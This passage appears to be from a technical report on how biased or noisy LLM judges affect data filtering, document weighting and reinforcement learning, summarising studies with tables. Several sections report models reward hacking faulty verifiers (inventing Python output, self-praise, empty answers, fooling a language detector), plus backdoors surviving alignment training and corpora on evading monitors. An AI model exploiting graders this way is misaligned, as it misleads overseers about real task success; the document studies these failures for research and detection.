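Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, list the theory's main assumptions, including that the arrows stay almost fixed during training and are roughly the same for different models. Pretraining may fit these assumptions less well because it changes a model far more than a short round of further training does. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect the method to be less effective on ordinary example answers than on preference pairs, because datasets of example answers are less varied and tend to pull the model towards some other behaviour.

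### Whether a tilt survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, behave well and reason through problems. A skew in the pretraining data matters less if these later stages remove its effect on the model.

Tice and colleagues found that a tilt in pretraining data can have a large effect. When they added many documents about AI systems behaving well, the models' misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's results were less worrying. In 2026 it studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final rounds of training, and found that the effects mostly vanished after reasoning training.

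The two results are compatible if some kinds of later training erase more than others. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which may replace habits the model picked up from documents. Both studies also used text chosen for its content, whereas an accidental bias in a filter would usually be weaker at the start, so less of it might remain. But nobody would know to look for that bias or train against it.

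Deliberately planted behaviours can be more durable. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite research in which a precisely designed backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, outlasted alignment training. Syla and Li mention similar results for models trained to behave deceptively. These cases resemble an attack on a filter more than an ordinary judging error, but an attacker could exploit an ordinary error to get poisoned text through, for example by writing harmful pages in Wikipedia's style if a classifier is known to overrate it.

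Later training is also better suited to changing a model's behavior than to teaching it material it never read. If a filter makes a model favor polished prose slightly too much, a few thousand examples of plain answers might correct it. But training on mathematics problems would not make up for a filter that removed most of the text in a dialect.

### The same miss rate in one genre

In the earlier example, a filter missed 10% of the 100,000 documents that explain how an AI could evade its monitors, leaving 10,000 in the corpus. The harm they do depends on whether they are spread evenly across genres or all belong to one.

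Suppose the documents describe 100 methods of evasion, with 1,000 documents on each. If the filter misses 10% at random, about 100 documents remain on every method. Now suppose the filter misses all fiction and catches everything else, and ten of the methods appear only in fiction while the others never do. The miss rate is still 10%, but now all 1,000 documents remain on each of those ten methods and none on the other 90. The number of methods the model learns depends on how many documents it needs:

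| Documents needed to learn a method | Methods learned, misses spread evenly | Methods learned, misses all in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 | 0 | 10 |

Concentrated misses are therefore worse than evenly spread ones when a model needs many examples to learn a method, and the reverse is true when it needs few. If every method appeared in every genre at the same rate, both kinds of miss would leave the same number of examples per method. But with concentrated misses, the model would have read about the methods only in stories, and it might or might not be able to use them in other contexts.

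A second filter also reduces random misses, but not systematic misses that both filters share. If the second filter independently misses 10% of documents, only about 1,000 of the evenly spread documents remain, or ten per method. If it also misses fiction, all 10,000 concentrated documents remain.

Wrongly removing good documents usually does more harm when the documents are all of one kind. In the earlier example, the filter removed 5% of the good documents, or 495,000. If these are spread evenly, 95% of the good documents on every subject and in every style remain, and a large model can probably learn nearly as much from them. If the 495,000 include every diary in the corpus and nothing else, the model may learn very little about how people write in private.

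### When a consistent error is harmless

An error affects filtered data only if it changes which documents pass. If a model scores every document too low by the same amount, a percentile threshold still selects the same documents. A bias about a feature that hardly varies in the corpus is also harmless, such as a bias against poetry when the corpus is a collection of court rulings.

A filter that removes little can't change the overall mixture much. The Hindi toxicity filter for LilMoo dropped 0.6% of a corpus of 83.6 million documents, or about half a million. If half of the corpus had been polished and half plain, and every dropped document had been plain, the polished share would have risen only from 50% to 50.3%. The filter could still seriously harm a small group, because half a million documents could include everything written in a rare dialect.

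Some systematic errors shift the corpus in a direction the developer wants anyway. A team building a reference assistant may not mind that its filter for educational value also prefers encyclopedic prose. The same scores would be a poor fit for a companion chatbot, which is a risk of reusing another project's classifier.

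## Weighting documents by score and using scores as rewards

Score weighting has no threshold, so even an error too small to change a filter's decision can change how much the model learns from a document. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the documents, and it can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### Weights that grow with the score

A common formula for turning scores into weights comes from robotics, where Peters and Schaal described it in 2007 as reward-weighted regression:

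*weight = exp(score ÷ β)*

Here exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Training multiplies each document's loss by its weight. Each extra point makes a document count 2.7 times as much if β is 1 point, and 1.4 times as much if β is 3 points. A uniformly strict judge does no harm, because taking 2 points off every score divides every weight by the same number.

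*QuRating* (2024) uses the same formula to set each document's sampling probability. As β shrinks towards zero, the method approaches picking only the highest-scoring documents, so filtering is an extreme form of weighting.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared reward-weighted regression with filtering, control tokens and two other methods. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Depending on the task, the models were meant to avoid toxic language, avoid revealing personal information, or write Python code in the standard style. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code.

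Control tokens gave the best overall results. They cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss of general ability. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text, but on personal information and code it lowered general ability more than any other method. Reward-weighted regression reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models less capable.

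The weights in these experiments were very mild. For toxicity, β was 1 and the reward ran from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for harmless, so the most toxic sentence counted 37% as much as a harmless one. For code, β was 10 and the reward was minus the number of style violations per character, so a 50-character line with one violation had a weight of 0.998. Korbak and colleagues chose the best of the β values they tried, but the results provide little evidence about weights that differ widely between documents.

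They also measured toxicity with the same classifier that had scored the training text. If the classifier missed some kind of insult, the trained model could have kept producing it without raising its measured toxicity.

A biased judge would probably affect control tokens much as it affects a filter. If it overrates polish, the "good" marker will appear mostly on polished text, and a model steered towards that marker will write polished text. But the model will still have been trained on the plain documents, so a developer who notices the bias can relabel them and train further. After filtering, the developer would have to go back to the discarded text.

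### Judges A and B with exponential weights

In the earlier comparison of equally accurate judges, judge A's score was quality plus random noise and judge B's was quality plus polish, each with a standard deviation of 1. Exponential weights have a simple effect on such bell curves. The curve for quality *q* is proportional to exp(−*q*² ÷ 2), and multiplying it by exp(*q* ÷ β) gives:

*exp(−q² ÷ 2 + q ÷ β) = constant × exp(−(q − 1 ÷ β)² ÷ 2)*

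This is the same bell curve, moved up by 1 ÷ β. With β = 1, a perfect judge raises average quality by 1 standard deviation. Judge A also multiplies each weight by a random factor, but this factor is independent of quality and polish, so average quality still rises by 1 and average polish stays at 0. Judge B instead multiplies each weight by an extra exp(polish ÷ β), which raises average polish by 1 as well.

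Random error seems to cost nothing here, whereas it weakened the filter's selection for quality. The cost is in how evenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted documents that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

*effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights*

Four documents with equal weights count as four. If their weights are 7, 1, 1 and 1, they count as only 10² ÷ (7² + 1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.9, because one document supplies most of the total weight. When scores follow a bell curve, the effective share of a large corpus is exp(−variance of the scores ÷ β²). The variance is 1 for a perfect judge and 2 for both A and B.

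| β | Shift in quality, any judge | Shift in polish, judge A | Shift in polish, judge B | Effective sample, perfect judge | Effective sample, judge A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 11% | 1.1% |

At β = 1, the effective sample size of the 10 million documents is about 3.7 million with a perfect judge and 1.4 million with judge A or B. Under judge A, the top 1% of documents by score carry 18% of the total weight, compared with 9% under a perfect judge. Many of these documents are in the top 1% partly by chance, and a model may memorise them because their weights are so high.

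A smaller β increases the shift towards polish under judge B and concentrates the weight on fewer documents under every judge. In the lowest row of the table, judge A's corpus has shrunk to the equivalent of about 111,000 documents. Chance would then typically move average polish by 0.003 standard deviations, still far less than the shift of 1.5 under judge B.

A developer can compensate for judge A's random error by raising β or by averaging several scores per document. Raising β to 1.41 keeps the effective sample at 37% but reduces the quality gain from 1 to 0.71, the same proportional loss as with the top-10% filter. Averaging nine scores with independent errors per document raises the effective sample from 14% to 33% at β = 1. With one score per document, the effective sample size is the same for both judges, so a developer can't use it to detect that one of them is selecting for polish.

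Weighting is less efficient than filtering in this example. Judge A's top-10% filter raised quality by 1.24 and kept a million equally weighted documents. Exponential weights strong enough to raise quality by the same amount leave an effective sample of about 460,000. But weighting gives every document some influence on training, which may matter for rare subjects and dialects.

### Noisier scores get more weight

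Exponential weighting also gives extra weight to any group of documents that the judge scores less consistently, even if the judge's errors on that group average zero. In the earlier corpus, half the stories are short and half are long. If both halves are equally honest and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for short stories and 1.5 for long ones, the long stories receive about 73% of the total weight at β = 1.

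The reason is that overrating a document adds more weight than underrating it removes. An error of +1.5 multiplies a weight by 4.5, and an error of −1.5 multiplies it by 0.22, so the two average to 2.35. Errors of plus and minus 0.5 average to only 1.13. For bell-curve noise, the ratio between the groups is:

*weight of long stories ÷ weight of short stories = exp((1.5² − 0.5²) ÷ (2 × β²))*

At β = 1 the ratio is 2.7. At β = 2 it falls to 1.3, which gives the long stories 56% of the weight, and at β = 0.67 it rises to about 9.5, which gives them 90%.

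A lenient filter would have under-represented the long stories, but exponential weights always favour the noisier group. One remedy is to rescale the weights so that each group keeps its original share. Another is to move each score towards the average before applying the formula, with noisier scores moving further, as in the most accurate filtering rule described earlier. With this adjustment, the long stories receive 44% of the weight, because their scores are less reliable evidence that any of them is especially honest.

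### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Weighting documents by score is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. *QuRating* shows that sampling documents by its formula approximates pretraining on a random subset and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer the model towards higher-scoring text.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to the same question and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

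If the verifier's errors are random, right answers earn 1 − *m* on average and wrong ones earn *f*, where *m* is again the share of right answers it rejects and *f* the share of wrong answers it rewards. If a share *p* of the answers are right, the average reward is *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Subtracting this average gives the expected training signal:

*right answer: (1 − m − f) × (1 − p)*

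*wrong answer: −(1 − m − f) × p*

A perfect verifier would give 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors therefore multiply both signals by the same number, usually called *J*:

*J = (1 − m) − f = true-positive rate − false-positive rate*

With the rates from the earlier example, 10% for *m* and 20% for *f*, *J* is 0.7. If a quarter of the answers are right, a right answer scores 0.525 above average and a wrong one 0.175 below. With a perfect verifier, those differences would be 0.75 and 0.25.

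*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average update shrinks by exactly this factor if training uses the differences as they are. Standard GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which noise changes too. In the example, this division lowers the factor from 0.7 to about 0.63.

As long as *J* is above zero, the average update still moves the LLM towards right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a mathematical model that random errors then slow learning but don't change its final result. With *J* at 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps. At zero the LLM learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

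They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, with random flips in the verdicts of the automatic tests. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. These are the results after 1,410 training steps:

| Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | *J* | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
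| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction near *J* = 0, as predicted. At the same *J*, rewarding incorrect programs did slightly more harm than rejecting correct ones. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

### When random errors lower the final result

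A developer with a fixed budget may have to stop training before a model slowed by random errors catches up. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty), and with it even unlimited training may not close the gap. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty.

If training uses rewards without dividing by their standard deviation, the best compromise multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(*J* ÷ β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. If a model starts with 20% of its answers right and β is 0.5, it ends with 65% right with a perfect verifier, but with 40% right when *J* is 0.5, however long it trains. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise also lowers the end point in standard GRPO with such a penalty.

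In their experiments on mathematics problems, which used a penalty and a fixed amount of training, the same random errors lowered accuracy by very different amounts in different models. With *f* at 30% and *m* at 40%, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 52.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 52.2% to 24.9% for Qwen3-4B.

Part of the loss may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs did not use ratio clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the model. In a short test, restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. They also cite work by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for some of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of learning,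 but a model can fail for other reasons.

A rise in test scores does not always show that the rewards were informative. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems, as it could reconstruct over half of them when given the first 60% of each.

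### Delay, plateau or collapse

*J* describes errors that stay random throughout training. Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when the model can learn to trigger an error. They used long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check every answer exactly. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new questions. Both models got roughly 20% of their answers right at the start.

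The researchers then built specific faults into the perfect verifier. Some runs had random flips. In others, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting marker, accepted wrong answers close to the right number, or accepted anything that contained a particular word. Afterwards they tested the models on 500 new questions:

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen, answers right | OLMo, answers right |
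|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

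Random errors mostly delayed learning, though with half of its right answers rejected, OLMo was still well behind when training ended. The formatting fault also only delayed learning, because the models learned to leave out the marker and then received accurate rewards.

Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer because the models had learned to produce near misses. *J* was then near zero, and nearly all the answers in a group earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. A verifier's *J* can therefore start high and fall because of what the model learns in training.

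Rewarding the single words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because the models tended to write a different kind of answer with each. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then usually worked through the sum properly, so accuracy levelled off well above its starting point. With "python", they began to write what looked like a Python program, followed by a block of invented output. In one example, the model gave about −33.05 as the answer to the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Training rewarded these answers anyway, and the models' ability to add collapsed.

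Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. It is positive if answers containing the trigger are truly better than average for their question, and negative if they are worse. They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
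|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" came from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to occur in worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it before the faulty reward could reinforce it. Phrases common in good answers became more frequent as those answers did, so the models found even the rarer of these phrases and then stopped improving.

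A bias that operates only sometimes may do much less damage. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers with "python" 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, a right answer earned twice as much on average as a wrong one with "python", and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. An LLM judge that overrates some feature only slightly may be more like the 50% verifier.

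The results also depend on what the model already does. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it. But the overall pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Biased judges of open-ended text

An arithmetic verifier is very different from an LLM that scores a story for honesty. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a setup closer to the LLM scorer. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of open-ended tasks, instruction following and health questions. A larger Qwen model scored the answers against written criteria. A second judge then added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the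 answer itself.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, beginning between steps 68 and 478. The other two were blessings in the instruction-following task and the special format in the health task, which the model never learned to use. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to find them in the time available.

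The model found a feature sooner if the feature tended to appear in otherwise good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early in training, and the model took 460 steps to exploit it on the health questions and 478 on the instructions. On the health questions, blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the model exploited them after 68 steps. There were only six such runs, but the order was the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

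After that, how fast a habit spread depended on how hard it was for the model to produce. When asked directly, the model included the chosen words every time but followed the special format only 66% of the time. On the instruction tasks, the share of high-scoring answers that used the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

Self-praise was harmful even though it was discovered late. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with it. The judge without the bonus was still an LLM with its own biases, so these experiments show only the effect of the added bias.

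If an honesty judge rewards polish, a model in training will probably discover this easily, because a capable model can produce polish on demand and polish often accompanies good writing. If the model learns to write polished stories that all score 10, the score no longer separates stories with honest AIs from stories with evasive ones. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest a plateau in that case. Collapse would be more likely if the judge rewarded something that tends to replace honest conduct, such as an AI character announcing its honesty instead of admitting what it did.

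Unplanned faults can cause failures like these too. Gupta and Joshi cite a case of an LLM judge that tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another case, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the models had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

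### Wrong rejections and errors out of the model's reach

Systematic false negatives often act like random noise in reinforcement learning because the model can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

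Wrong rejections still harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite *TinyV* (2026), in which a rule-based checker rejected correct answers because of their format or notation. Models trained with that checker averaged 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a small language model overturned the wrong rejections. If a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, all those answers earn zero reward and the model learns nothing from the questions.

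Some systematic errors reward wrong answers without giving the model anything it can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these errors either stay bounded or reduce accuracy gradually. In one experiment, incomplete tests wrongly accepted some faulty programs. This raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the share wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps. In another experiment, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Replacing 10% of them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

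Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Why a fixed corpus behaves differently

A rare habit usually stays rare when a fixed corpus is weighted by score, even if the judge overrates it. Suppose 0.1% of the stories contain an AI that announces its own honesty, and the judge overrates those stories by 3 points. With β at 1 point, weighting makes each of them count about 20 times as much, but they make up only about 2% of the weighted corpus. If a model trained on that corpus wrote a new one with the same 2%, weighting it by the same judge's scores would raise the share to 29%, and a third round would raise it to 89%. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of step hundreds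 of times, so a habit that is almost absent at the start can end up in most of what the model writes.

Random errors can last longer in a fixed corpus than in reinforcement learning, where each batch of new answers brings new errors that cancel over many steps. A fixed corpus normally keeps the scores from a single run of the judge. If the developer trains on it for several passes, an overrated thriller gets the same excessive weight every time. Training for longer does not correct this, so random errors in a fixed corpus can affect more than the speed of learning.

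Errors that affect a whole subject or genre also matter more when scores weight a fixed corpus than when they serve as rewards. If a judge overrates every sea story by 2 points, every answer to a prompt asking for a sea story gets the same 2 extra points, and GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's average. When the same judge's scores weight a corpus, the extra points remain, and sea stories get too much weight relative to other documents.

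The effects of wrong rejections differ even more between reinforcement learning and pretraining data selection. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to satisfy a faulty verifier by switching to Chinese or dropping a formatting marker, but the text of a diary already in the corpus is fixed. If the judge underrates diaries, the model trains on fewer of them. A systematic false negative that would only delay reinforcement learning can therefore remove a whole kind of writing from pretraining.

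A total collapse like the one with "python" is less likely when a model trains on a fixed corpus. GRPO lowers the probability of answers with below-average rewards, so a faulty verifier can train a model to stop doing arithmetic correctly. Filtering and weighting only reduce how often, or how strongly, the model learns from a document.

Many projects now fall between weighting documents by score and using scores as rewards, because they train on documents that a language model wrote and a judge selected. If a developer generates the documents once and keeps the best, the judge's bias can only favour what the writing model already produces. If the developer then trains the writing model on the selected documents and repeats the process, results from reinforcement learning become a much better guide to the effects of that bias.

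## How to tell the two kinds of error apart

No single test can separate the target quality, constant offset, side-feature error and remainder that make up a score. Each test changes one part of the scoring, such as the run, the prompt, the judge or the text, and keeps the rest fixed. The simplest tests need only more calls to a judge, while the most demanding need human readers or newly trained models.

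### Score the same documents again

Scoring a document several times with the same prompt measures how much a judge's scores vary by chance. In Yagubyan's experiment, each of the two judges compared every pair of answers 50 times. The share of verdicts that differed from the majority, called the flip rate, averaged about 14%, but the median across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Eight of the 29 questions had a rate above 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% was possible because a tie counted as a third verdict.

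The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach even 90%. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so verdicts would probably flip less often on pairs with a clearer difference in quality.

For numerical scores, a developer can split the variance into a part that changes between runs and a part that repeats:

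*run variance = average variance among repeated scores of the same document*

*repeatable variance = variance of the documents' average scores − run variance ÷ number of runs*

Suppose the honesty judge scores 200 stories five times each. The average variance within a story is 0.36, and the variance of the 200 averages is 5.96. The averages still contain some run-to-run variation, with a variance of 0.36 ÷ 5, and subtracting it leaves a repeatable variance of 5.89. Run-to-run variation therefore makes up about 6% of the variance in single scores.

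This share depends on how much the documents differ. In Yagubyan's data it was 44.7%, even though repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. Nearly all the answers averaged above 9, so they differed little in quality.

The 5.89 includes both real differences in honesty and every error the judge repeats, and scoring the documents again cannot separate them. Sunkavalli concludes from a study of essay scoring that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". Nine of the 12 judges in the study reached a reliability of 0.8 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Yet the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56.

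### Reword the prompt and reorder the rubric

A developer normally scores a whole corpus with one prompt, so any error from its wording affects every document. Zhu points out that repeated runs cannot measure this error, because they keep the wording fixed. To test for it, a developer can write several prompts with the same criteria and compare the scores.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed only the layout of a rubric with levels from 1 to 5. They listed the levels in reverse or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Five judges scored the same answers with temperature set to zero. These are the percentages of scores that changed on the largest of the four test sets, which has 2,780 answers:

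| Judge | Reverse order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.29 points on average when the order was reversed, so a score that changed usually moved by one level. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation, which can occur even at temperature zero.

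As with small edits to the text, the share of scores that change does not show whether the error is random or systematic. The developer also has to compare the average change in score across groups of documents, such as long and short stories.

Two other studies suggest that the effect of wording depends on the judge and the task. Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten questions with both judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Sunkavalli rewrote the essay rubrics and ranked the judges by severity under each version. The two rankings were similar in Portuguese (Kendall correlation 0.89) but much less similar in English (0.56).

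Rewording can also have little effect on an average even when it changes many individual scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 chatbot responses for safety using several prompts. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating. Another 12.4% came from wordings that made some judges stricter and others more lenient. Li and colleagues counted changes to single scores, many of which would cancel in an average.

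*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats prompt variants as repeated measurements of one quantity, each with its own distortion. Its statistical model estimates the distortions and the shared quantity together. But if the LLM prefers polished writing under every wording, that preference becomes part of the shared quantity, and this test cannot detect it. Using only a few wordings also gives an imprecise estimate of how much wording matters, as Zhu calculates for three.

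### Change the judge

A second judge can expose errors that the first repeats under every wording of the prompt. In Messing's safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Scoring more responses would not have reduced the judge's share, because a judge's leniency or strictness affects every response it scores. In Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included it.

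The variance decomposition extends to several judges and wordings. If *J* judges each score a document with *P* wordings and *R* runs per wording, the error variance of the average score is roughly:

*error variance = (severity + judge-by-document) ÷ J + (wording + wording-by-document) ÷ P + run ÷ (J × P × R)*

Severity is the variance in judges' overall strictness, and judge-by-document is the variance from their disagreements about particular documents. The wording terms are defined the same way. The formula omits the smaller effects of particular combinations of judge and wording.

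In Sunkavalli's essay data for one wording, the variance on the 1,000-point scale was 4,048 from severity, 3,471 from judge-by-essay disagreement and 1,877 from run-to-run variation. One run of one judge therefore has an error variance of about 9,400. Averaging three runs of that judge reduces it to about 8,100, while averaging one run from each of three judges reduces it to about 3,100.

Which variances matter depends on how the developer will use the scores. Kishore recommends one reliability coefficient for ranking and another for fixed cut-offs:

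*reliability = document variance ÷ (document variance + error variance)*

The error variance for ranking excludes the judge's severity. With Sunkavalli's figures, one run of one judge has a reliability of 0.72 for ranking essays and 0.60 for applying a fixed pass mark.

Both figures may be too high. If all 12 judges overrate polished essays, those essays get higher averages, and the decomposition counts this as a real difference between essays.

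The test also works on two versions of the same judge. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. In simulated checks, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes studied. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A developer whose provider updates the judge partway through scoring a corpus could use such a check to avoid mixing scores from two scales.

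### When nine judges count as two

When judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but they can also be wrong when they agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine leading models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators was treated as the correct answer.

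For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

*effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)*

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

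All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On a second dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time.

Changing the prompt or the temperature hardly affected the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.9. Using models from different companies also helped little, since the average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same company.

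*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that judges' errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53 on average) than between families (0.34). Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge.

Part of the correlation Kohli found may come from doubtful labels. If the human majority chose the wrong answer, nine correct judges would all appear to make the same error. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes. By the same calculation, ten human annotators per item had between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. In all these tasks the judges chose from a few fixed answers, so the correlation may differ for scores from 0 to 10.

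If several judges all give a polished thriller an 8 for honesty, the developer learns little about whether they share a bias toward polished writing.

### Edit one feature and keep the content

A developer can detect a shared preference without reference labels by editing documents. The developer makes two versions of each document that differ in one side feature, such as length or spelling, and has the judge score both. Both versions are equally honest, so the effect of honesty cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The earlier experiments with typos and Wikipedia-style rewrites used this method.

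Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested programs for checking mathematical answers on mathematically identical rewrites of correct answers. Depending on its configuration, a checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. They also cite an experiment on a model that had learned during training to earn higher rewards for its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's answers after training, 43% of the gain disappeared, which showed that this part of the reward had depended on the wording.

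The test compares each document with its own edited version, so it needs few documents. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 200 edited documents give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points.

The edits must leave the target quality unchanged, which is difficult when that quality is honesty. If an editor polishes a robot's clumsy confession, the new version may also admit the mistake more clearly and deserve a higher score. Human readers can check a sample of the pairs for such changes. Another check is to score a neutral rewrite that keeps the original style, because any change in its score comes from the rewriting itself.

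Some features, such as genre, are almost impossible to change without changing the content. The test also covers only the features a developer thinks to edit.

### Check whether the criteria explain the verdict

Some judges score several criteria before giving an overall verdict. The developer can then test whether the verdict follows from the criteria, using regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares chatbot answers. Their judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving a verdict:

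*verdict = constant + weighted sum of the five ratings + unexplained part*

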